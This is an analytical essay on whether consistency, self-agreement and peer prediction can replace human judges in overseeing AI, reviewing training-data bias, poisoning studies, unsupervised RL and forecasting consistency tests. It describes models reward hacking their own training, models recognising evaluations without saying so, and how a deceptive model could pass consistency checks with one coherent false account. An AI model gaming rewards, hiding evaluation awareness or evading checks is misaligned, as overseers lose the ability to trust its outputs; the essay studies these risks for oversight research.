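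Governments backed some of the writers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an open training dataset with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. It found substantial overlap in 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them. State media's share can be higher in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that it makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

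To see whether such text matters, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, an old open model, extra pretraining on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers when asked in Chinese than in English, but the cause is less certain because their training data are secret. The paper's audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete memorised state-media phrases at substantially higher rates. The text is therefore still in training data, though this doesn't show that the newer models' answers are more slanted.

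Waight and colleagues suspect that institutions have the most influence when they phrase their key ideas consistently. Consistent phrasing is a particular problem for coherence because answers that repeat an official line are easy to predict from one another.

The people who select the training text also shape the prior, sometimes by accident. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a quality filter that had learned to favor shorter texts. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined 16 filters and found that African American Language was more common in unfiltered text. Some of these filters use a language model to rate quality, so one model's prior affects which text shapes the next model's prior.

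Selection can also be deliberate. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) filtered out Russian state propaganda, citing a network of websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data. This seems a sensible precaution, but it makes the developers' view of what counts as propaganda part of the prior.

Later training adds to what a model learned earlier without erasing it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding more documents about good behaviour reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The effects were weaker after further training but didn't disappear.

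Qiu and colleagues compared three kinds of prior from the Qwen3 family: pretrained models, chat models trained on human preferences, and models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers. They measured the coherence of eight other models' answers to research questions, then checked how well it tracked those models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better answer. As the priors got larger, the trend was best for pretrained models, then reasoning models, then chat models. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as preference training pulling coherence away from truthfulness. That may be right, but eight models is a small sample. The ratings also reflect what voters liked, so the experiment relied on human judges to decide which prior was best.

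### When the search goes too far

Even a good prior can give bad results if the search pushes too hard for coherence. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. Over 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling, the science answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones. Asked about photosynthesis, the model eventually wrote of "a sacred invitation to explore" the creativity of biochemistry. A single style makes the answers easier to predict from one another, though the questions hadn't asked for one. Qiu and colleagues say they chose this example partly because the effect was clear, and two other setups gave less consistent results.

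The researchers saw a milder version of the problem when a small Llama model answered school maths questions. Some runs collapsed into a narrow set of poor answers, so they generated half of the new answers from the original prompt instead of the current answers. With this change, accuracy on questions left out of the process rose from about 30% to about 40%, so the method can produce real gains. They also recommend stopping when accuracy or readability starts to fall, and a developer would have to measure both separately.

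### A vast record or a single judge

None of this shows that a human judge would be better, because a prior built from many people's judgements could still deserve more trust than any one of them. A pretrained model draws on millions of writers, including experts in almost every field, while a rater may have three minutes and no relevant training. We can also test a model on thousands of questions with known answers.

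Comparing answers can reveal deception that even a weak model would otherwise miss. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to groups of hard maths problems and ones meant to be wrong but convincing. A tiny model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it scored them directly. But when the researchers measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. This is encouraging, although GPT-5 was only following an instruction to deceive, and a model trained against the coherence score might learn to tell lies that fit together.

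Qiu and colleagues argue that the search will usually reject conspiracy theories because they contradict so much of a model's pretraining data. Their condition is that the true set of answers must have higher coherence than the average set drawn from the prior. This doesn't guarantee that the search will choose the true set. Suppose a false set has a probability of 0.4, the true set has 0.3, and thirty others have 0.01 each. The true set's coherence is −1.74, above the average of −3.04, but the search would still choose the false set. A developer also can't check the condition without knowing the true answers.

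The case for a vast record also assumes that the writers' mistakes cancel out. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. If a model only copied these frequencies, the correct solution would get 50% of the probability shared between it and all the possible wrong ones. In an 86-million-parameter model, it got 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they all followed one false rule. The small shortfall from 50% came from differences in length.

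The same contrast appeared in models with up to 3 billion parameters. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models preferred it in 72% of comparisons. The exception was a different kind of false rule, which models partly resisted for reasons Krestnikov can't yet explain. In real text, a false rule would often contradict other things people have written, which might help a model reject it. But models showed no preference for real Wikipedia paragraphs over versions that consistently replaced one name with another, such as "France" with "Japan". These models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, the results suggest that a larger record, like a larger group of raters, helps most with mistakes people make independently and less with biases they share.

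Tests with known answers can show whether a prior is generally reliable, but they can easily miss tampering. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted training documents that made models produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Without the phrase, the models behaved normally, so ordinary test questions would not have revealed the problem. Gibberish is easy to notice when it appears, but a false answer may not be. One person could write 250 documents, so training on a vast amount of text doesn't necessarily limit any one contributor's influence.

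False information can also do damage without a secret phrase. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a study from NYU Langone, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of harm. It proposes checking a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Someone still has to compile the database correctly, but a doctor can read and correct its individual entries, which isn't possible with the pretrained prior.

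## What happens when a model is trained on its own agreement

Internal coherence maximization searches for labels that fit together under a fixed model. A developer can also reward a model for agreeing with itself, which changes the model with every round. When developers train models on maths, they usually reward solutions whose final answer matches a known correct one. Two methods from 2025 use this kind of training without the correct answers.

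### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions themselves without showing it the answers. Each question goes through four steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and finds the most common one.
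3. The program keeps 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The next vote uses the updated model.

With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba's Qwen family, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. Llama 3.1 8B went from 4.6% to 10.0% on the same questions, and from 48.6% to 63.7% on an easier set called MATH-500. One Mistral model got 0.8% of the AIME questions right before training and none after.

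A model trained on its own votes can become more accurate than those votes. On one set of questions, a small Qwen model's solutions after this training were on average more than 20 percentage points more accurate than the original model's majority vote.

Zuo and colleagues think part of the explanation is that a wrong vote can still produce mostly correct rewards. On AIME, the most common answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Suppose 17 out of 100 solutions share one wrong answer, 5 are correct, and the other 78 have scattered wrong answers. The vote picks the shared wrong answer, but the 78 scattered solutions still correctly get zero reward. However, the 17 wrong solutions are rewarded and the 5 correct ones are not, so training on this question still pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

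### Rewarding confidence

Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, doesn't need a vote. It rewards solutions according to how far the model's probabilities for each next token, or short piece of text, are from uniform:

self-certainty = average over the solution's tokens of KL(U‖p)

Here p is the model's distribution and U gives every token the same probability. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, a 50/50 split would score 0, a 90/10 split 0.51, and a 99/1 split 1.61, with natural logarithms. The model writes seven solutions to each question, and training makes the ones that score above average more likely.

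Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with different rewards:

| Reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Intuitor did slightly worse on maths, but it was the only one of the three that improved the model's code. It also raised accuracy on harder maths from 43.6% to 47.6% for a Llama model and from 30.2% to 37.2% for OLMo 2, a fully open model. Both had already been trained to follow instructions. A pretrained Llama model started and stayed near zero.

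### A worked example

Suppose a model answers question A correctly 60% of the time and question B correctly 40% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer to B when it is wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for what majority-vote training does. If the most common answer has probability p, then after an idealised round of training it has probability

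p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

where k = e^(1/β), and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the model of the previous round. With k set to 2, each round doubles the odds of the most common answer:

| Round | Correct on A | Correct on B | Average accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 50% | 86% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 98% |

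The reward rises towards 100% while accuracy doesn't change. If 70% of questions were like A and 30% like B, accuracy would rise from 54% to 69% in five rounds, so the method can work well when most majority answers are correct. The method would also help on B if the wrong answers were scattered, because the correct answer could then win the vote with 40%.

Each round of real training moves a model only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that training still converges on the original majority answer if that answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely. They also trained a small Qwen model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

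But training on one question can change a model's answers to others. When He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong solutions, it began to answer two other problems correctly. This kind of transfer may explain how test-time training can outperform the original vote.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. One is chance. With eight solutions to question B, the less common answer would win outright about 17% of the time, and taking more samples makes this rarer. The other is that the model's most probable answer is wrong, in which case more samples make that answer more likely to win. Wang and colleagues say this bias generally can't be identified "without external supervision".

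### Gains from random rewards

An improvement in accuracy doesn't show that majority voting is a reliable way to judge answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points. Rewards based on correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. The paper's first version also reported gains of 27.1 points for majority voting and 24.1 for deliberately incorrect labels. On this model, majority voting beat random rewards by less than 6 points.

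Researchers still disagree about why random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math's scores. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on how much each update can change the model, which can favour behaviour that was already common. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it doesn't run, and the share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes two rival explanations. The first is that the model had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025. The second is that strong models can improve even when the reward is uninformative.

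Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments. But the difference between model families isn't consistent across studies. Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards badly damaged Qwen2.5-3B. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the result depends on the starting model and the prompt, and that the pattern is similar in Qwen and Llama. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also found discrepancies between the starting scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and official or standardised evaluations. They argue that a trained model should at least beat what the original can do with a better prompt.

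The Llama results from Zuo and colleagues are therefore better evidence for majority voting than their larger Qwen gains, but the Llama results would also be more convincing alongside a test with random rewards.

### What happens when training continues

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new competition questions as at the start. On DAPO, a difficult set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 updates and then collapsed, while training on correct answers continued to help. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every question with "1" and some random words.

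*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen model that learned to answer 0 to everything, so all its solutions agreed and earned the full reward. After 846 updates on science questions, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but still gave 0 as its final answer.

Confidence rewards can fail sooner. In *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), most pretrained Qwen models improved for about 20 updates and then declined, eventually doing worse than before training. The early gains came mainly from following instructions better, not from better reasoning. The models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a correction. Qwen2.5-Math, however, kept improving. Zhao and colleagues reported stable training with Intuitor, but their main runs on the smaller models lasted only 58 updates. Their original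 settings made larger Qwen models collapse almost immediately, so they changed the prompt and slowed down the training.

He and colleagues tried to rule out bad settings as the cause. They tuned five rewards, and nearly every version eventually got worse. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 updates. The type of failure depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of a solution led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition.

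Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, including all of the results from Shafayat and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues. However, a pretrained Llama model also collapsed within 40 updates in a test by He and colleagues, while a Qwen model with extra training on worked solutions stayed stable throughout the same test. The amount of data also matters. Over 600 updates, a small Qwen model was stable when trained on 128 problems or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. This may be why test-time training on the 30 AIME questions looks so much safer than training on DAPO.

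### Why agreement stops tracking the truth

Before training, a model's solutions often agree because separate attempts have reached the correct answer, while mistakes are more likely to differ, so agreement is reasonable evidence of correctness. But training rewards agreement however it comes about, and always answering "1" is much easier than solving competition problems. The starting model almost never answered this way, so the correlation between agreement and correctness measured at the start is not evidence of what happens when it does.

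The formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for human approval also applies here. In idealised training, accuracy rises only if, among the answers the model currently gives, correct ones tend to earn higher rewards. Each update changes those answers, so measuring this correlation once doesn't guarantee that later updates will help.

The model can therefore fail in two ways, and only one is easy to see. If it starts answering "1" to every question, anyone reading the outputs would notice. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the reward and the model's distance from its starting point also jumped when it collapsed this way. But on a question like B, the model's confidence and reward rise just as they do on A, so the developer can't detect the failure from either one.

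### What the remedies rely on

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy starts to fall. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to find when accuracy peaked. Accuracy on other test sets peaked at nearly the same time. This reduces the trust required, since the developer needs about 174 correct labels instead of 17,400. But all these sets were competition maths, and the developer must assume that accuracy on questions nobody can answer peaks at the same point. Stopping early also doesn't fix the model's answers to question B, which get worse from the first round.

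A method described as label-free can still depend on correct labels in a way that is easy to miss. He et al. propose using the time before collapse to predict which models would benefit from training on correct answers, and say that this needs no correct labels. But they define collapse as the point where the reward's accuracy falls below 1%, and they measure that accuracy against the true reward.

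Another remedy is to keep the model close to its original version. If the penalty in the worked example were always measured against the original model, training would stop after the first round, with 75% on A and 25% on B. This limits the benefit of training as much as the harm. In practice the penalty is often weak. Shafayat and colleagues set it to 0.001, which would make k equal to e^1000 in the idealised formula, so it would barely restrain the model.

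They had more success when they took the original model's majority answers once and never updated them. Training became much more stable and worked about as well. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite when they used confidence to score solutions. With a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to add an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. The results probably differ because nothing the model writes can change a frozen list of answers, whereas a frozen scorer has to evaluate whatever new text the model writes. In both cases, the developer has to trust the original model, even where it is confidently wrong.

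Developers can also be more selective about which votes to use. Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse over three passes through the data by keeping only the third of DAPO where the votes agreed most, which can be identified without knowing the correct answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly rewards an answer only when agreement is strong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses agreement across rephrased versions of a question, and its method stayed stable on three Qwen models whose performance declined sharply under ordinary voting. These methods should remove many weak majorities like the one on B, but not a wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time however the question is phrased.

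Correcting that kind of mistake requires information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check solutions, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. In a study by He and colleagues, the model checked its own work on number puzzles, where finding a sum that reaches a target is hard but checking one is easy. Performance kept improving without the usual collapse. But the pretrained model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts the researchers wrote, so its training still depended on how a person had worded the test.

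## Who designs the consistency tests

A model trained on its own agreement can settle on a wrong answer because the training only compares its attempts at the same question. A developer can also check whether its answers to different questions follow rules that any correct set of answers must follow. Contrast-consistent search applies a rule about negation inside a model, and ICM uses a similar rule when it assigns labels. The same kind of check on a finished model's ordinary output can expose mistakes that nobody would spot by reading one answer.

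### Finding a chess engine's mistakes

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out the general method. The tester picks questions that are related in a known way, works out what that relationship implies about the correct answers, and checks whether the model's answers fit. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing any of the correct answers.

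The main example was Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human. It scores each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Few people could say whether a score of 0.3 is right, but any player knows that the score should stay the same if White and Black swap positions and the other side is to move. Across 400,000 positions from real games, the two scores differed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases. Other tests found more errors. When a position allows only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the score, but the score moved by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of cases. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68%, then at zero after the move it had recommended.

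Large errors were rare, and became rarer when Leela searched more deeply before scoring a position. But eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. So a very strong system can still make mistakes that an amateur can prove are wrong.

### Pricing a contradiction

Consistency tests suit forecasts because the correct answer may not exist for years. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models against ten rules of probability. One is that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Another is that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both A and B.

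They measured violations by arbitrage, which means making bets that are certain to profit. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a candidate will win and a 60% chance that the candidate won't. If it had to trade at these prices, we could charge it 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if the candidate loses. We would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened.

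Paleka and colleagues used a market in which prices move as people trade, so the guaranteed profit is smaller. For a probability p for an event and q for its negation, it is

profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the profit is −2 ln(0.447 + 0.548), or about 0.01. The trader makes it by moving the two prices to about 45% and 55%, which add up to 100%. The calculation therefore gives both a penalty and a corrected forecast, but the correction uses no information about the candidate.

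In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) took this further by searching across all of a model's forecasts at once for the best Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. They asked 15 models about the next day's returns for various stocks and found guaranteed profits of 0.2% to 20% of the money staked.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Andrews and Sarkar found that the more coherent models were usually more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The rank correlation between incoherence and Brier score was 0.91. However, some of the models may have seen the outcomes during training, which would make them look both coherent and accurate.

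Paleka and colleagues found more moderate correlations for their ten rules combined, 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. The rule about conditional probabilities had the highest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71. They acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

The relationship between consistency and accuracy weakens when someone deliberately makes a model more consistent. When Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with arbitrage-corrected ones, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, GPT-5.1, groups of its own related forecasts, told it which rules applied,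 and asked it to reconcile them. This removed every violation but made its Brier score 4% worse.

The researchers' own method trained a second model on the forecasts, the reasoning behind them and the real outcomes of past questions, with a penalty for inconsistency. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency. Without the penalty, the Brier score improved by about the same amount, 9.7%. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from the outcomes and the reasoning, while the penalty mostly made the forecasts more consistent.

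Accuracy can also improve while some kinds of consistency get worse. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small Qwen model on real outcomes, which made it a better forecaster and reduced its arbitrage violations by 15% overall. But its violations of the negation rule, the simplest of the ten, rose by 46%.

### When two graders disagree

We can use the same logic to test the graders of AI output. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) asks in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* what we can prove about graders from their disagreements alone. Suppose two graders each mark ten answers right or wrong, and they disagree on six. Exactly one grader is wrong in each disagreement, so they have made at least six mistakes between them, and one of them must have made at least three. That grader is at most 70% accurate. If the developer requires 80%, the alarm should sound,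 even though nobody knows the correct marks.

If two graders disagree on a share d of the answers, at least one has an accuracy of 1 − d/2 or lower. The proof doesn't show which one, and it doesn't assume that the graders make mistakes independently. Corrada-Emmanuel's version also covers more than two possible grades and sets a separate requirement for each. It checks every possible number of correct answers of each kind and raises an alarm if none would let all the graders meet the requirements.

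The paper's worked example shows that someone still has to check the proof. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose A, B or a tie for each. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they can't both be more than 50% accurate in all three categories, but the published counts allow it. The graders agreed on 3 As, 10 Bs and 3 ties. In the other nine cases, they split between A and B twice, between a tie and A once, and between a tie and B six times. Suppose they were right whenever they agreed, and the correct answers to the rest were A for both A/B splits, B for five of the six tie/B splits, and a tie for the remaining two. Each grader would then be at least 60% accurate in every category. Human experts' labels suggest that both graders did fall short, but the counts alone don't prove it.

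Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that the general method has limits, because logical consistency can't establish that a test is valid, meaning it measures what it should. If the two graders in the simple example had agreed on all ten answers, the alarm would not have gone off, even if they were wrong about every one.

### What a passed test leaves open

A failed test proves that there is an error, provided that the rule applies, but it doesn't show where the error is. Yuan and colleagues imagine a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because a win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. This improves both if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it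 had been correct.

Passing a test proves much less, because a false account can be consistent. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% can't lose to arbitrage. In a less extreme case, a model forecasting a three-candidate election can give any one candidate a 98% chance and the other two 1% each. All three possible forecasts obey the rules of probability, so the tests can't identify the real favourite.

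More rules make some false accounts harder to maintain. Answering 50% to everything passes seven of the ten tests from Paleka and colleagues, including negation, but it would fail if we asked for each of three candidates' chance of winning, because the total would be 150%. They expect that passing a wide variety of tests is difficult without a consistent picture of the world. That seems right for a model that makes careless mistakes, but it's much less reassuring if the model has a consistent but mistaken picture or is trying to mislead.

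A better set of logical rules would not solve this problem either. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) relies on the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of forecasts is safe from arbitrage if and only if some probability distribution could have produced it. A model that passes the full arbitrage test therefore can't fail any further test of probabilistic coherence on the same answers, and only information from outside those answers can show that it is wrong.

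### What the designer decides

The designer first chooses which relations must hold. The rule about an event and its negation is uncontroversial, but other rules depend on judgements about the subject. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a very old model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model switched from refusing bail to granting it after they made the record worse. It is sensible to require that a worse record never help a suspect, but that is a judgement about justice, and someone also had to decide which records were worse. Andrews makes a similar point about tests of decisions under uncertainty. The standard rules forbid preferring known risks to unknown ones, though some people would want a cautious system to have that preference.

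Someone must also decide which cases count as equivalent. Rotating a chessboard produces an equivalent position only if there are no pawns, which move in one direction, and castling is impossible. Ordinary language is harder, because a paraphrase can subtly change a question. Yuan and colleagues had one language model write the related questions and another check them, then reviewed 50 approved groups of each of three types by hand. They found no mistakes, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8% for each type. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, a language model also decided which outcomes implied one another. A test without a human judge may therefore still rely on an AI to judge how its cases are related.

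The tolerance also affects the results, since models rarely give probabilities that add up to exactly 100%. Paleka and colleagues counted a violation once the arbitrage profit reached 0.01, a threshold they chose to match the 50% and 60% in the example above. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation test 58% of the time on one set of questions. Fluri and colleagues counted a "strong" violation only when the total was more than 20 percentage points from 100%, which would exclude the 50% and 60% pair. The results also depend on how the size of a violation is measured. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but the arbitrage formula penalizes them more than five times as heavily because it penalizes errors more near 0% and 100%.

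The designer also picks the questions. When Fluri and colleagues searched for chess positions that would expose contradictions, they found up to nine times as many serious failures as with random positions. Andrews and Sarkar usually asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, about each event in a separate conversation. When they put all 14 events for a stock in the same prompt, the model's incoherence almost disappeared. Adding a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning made the incoherence significantly worse. A developer could therefore get a good or bad score by choosing the questions and prompts, without breaking any rule.

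### The labels behind label-free tests

Finally, the designer chooses how to show that the tests work, which usually requires knowing the correct answers. Paleka and colleagues could report a link between consistency and accuracy only because they had questions with known outcomes. For the news questions, they checked the outcomes with an AI search tool that was wrong less than 5% of the time in their testing. They also left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have made the link look unfairly strong.

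Labels can also help a designer choose among tests, but the choice may not carry over to new questions. On questions from forecasting websites, models that broke the negation rule less tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.60. On the news questions, such models tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.36. A designer with only the first set would have kept negation as a signal of accuracy and been misled on the second.

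Other referee-free schemes have the same dependence. Researchers have used correct answers to pick the layer for contrast-consistent search, to decide when to stop training on majority votes, and to report that ICM matches human labels. This takes far fewer labels than marking every answer, but the developer still has to assume that a method that works on questions people can answer also works on questions they can't. Consistency tests can't check that assumption, because a method may give consistent but wrong answers to the harder questions.

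### Models that know the tests

A model can give matching answers without seeing all the questions. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and then answer both. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, even though GPT-4 still received each question separately. Consistency across paraphrased questions got slightly worse, so the model did better on one test without becoming more consistent in general.

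A deceptive model could do something similar with all the rules by picking one false account and answering every question as if it were true. Separate copies could do this without communicating, as long as they all picked the same account. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their measure might learn to score well without forecasting better, and suggest having an adversary write new tests aimed at its weak points. Those tests would catch a deceptive model that contradicts itself, but not one whose false account is consistent.

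A model may also behave well only when it thinks it is being tested, and models can often tell. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the activations of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. At the best layer, the probes ranked a test prompt above an ordinary one more than 70% of the time for every model. This shows that the models' activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the models use it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank report, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, so a tester who relied on the model to mention its suspicions would miss most of them.

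It's less clear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used the model's internal activity to look for cases where this awareness had shaped a choice. A judge model found evidence of this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed or in which direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

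Consistency tests may be especially easy for a model to recognise, since few users ask whether two loosely related events will both happen. Paleka and colleagues had to filter out combinations such as SpaceX's valuation and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A developer could make the tests less obvious by taking a real user's question and later asking related ones in separate conversations. This would make it harder for a model to be consistent only during tests, but it wouldn't expose a model whose false answers are always consistent with each other.

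### Are public rules easier to trust than a judge?

Defenders of these tests can argue, with good reason, that the rules are public, few and open to inspection, while a judge's mind is none of these things. The ten rules from Paleka and colleagues fit in a small table, and a student could verify each one, so nobody has to trust the character, mood or honesty of the person who wrote them. A human rater may not notice that someone has swapped the choice they are defending, but anyone can recalculate an arbitrage profit, and a reader can find the mistake in the no-knowledge alarm example because Corrada-Emmanuel published the counts. For the narrow job of finding contradictions, I see no good reason to prefer a human judge.

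The argument is weaker for the test questions than for the rules. Yuan and colleagues used three types of relation, but their test set had 11,472 questions, most of them written by a language model. Few people will read them all, and a mistake in one could make a correct forecast look wrong. Publishing the questions would let outsiders check them but also let developers train on them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules and keep the questions secret until after the test, which means trusting whoever holds the questions until then.

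A judge who has read the polls can also say which candidate is the favourite, though the judge may be wrong. The rules of probability can't identify the favourite because all three election forecasts satisfy them, so a developer who replaces the judge with those rules still needs another source of information about the election.

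## Peer prediction: scoring models by how well they predict one another

Peer prediction tries to give people a reason to report honestly by rewarding reports that help predict other people's reports. Economists developed the idea to get honest reviews from people, and researchers have since applied it to language models. It is attractive for oversight because a very small model can replace a strong judge. The main risk is that participants who all lie in the same way can score as well as honest ones.

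### Honest reviews without a right answer

A website that pays for product reviews usually has nothing to check them against. It could pay reviewers for agreeing with each other, but Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, explain why this can reward dishonest reviews. Suppose half of all products are good and half are poor, and that 85% of customers like a good product but only 45% like a poor one. When a customer dislikes a product, there is still a 54% chance that the next customer will like it, so a reviewer paid for agreement can expect to earn more by posting a positive review.

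Miller and colleagues instead use each review to predict the next one. The site pays the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the review that actually arrives. After a good review it predicts another good one with a probability of 71%, and after a bad review the figure is 54%. A disappointed customer can therefore expect:

- 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69 for an honest review
- 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75 for a false one

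The site can add a constant to make the payments positive. Customers earn more by reporting honestly, but only if the site knows the 50%, 85% and 45% and the customers believe the same numbers, an assumption called a shared prior.

The next customer also has to be honest. If everybody posts a good review regardless of their experience, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, whereas honest customers average −0.63. Nobody gains by becoming the only honest reviewer, so universal praise is also an equilibrium, with a higher average score. Getting participants to settle on the honest equilibrium instead is the problem of equilibrium selection.

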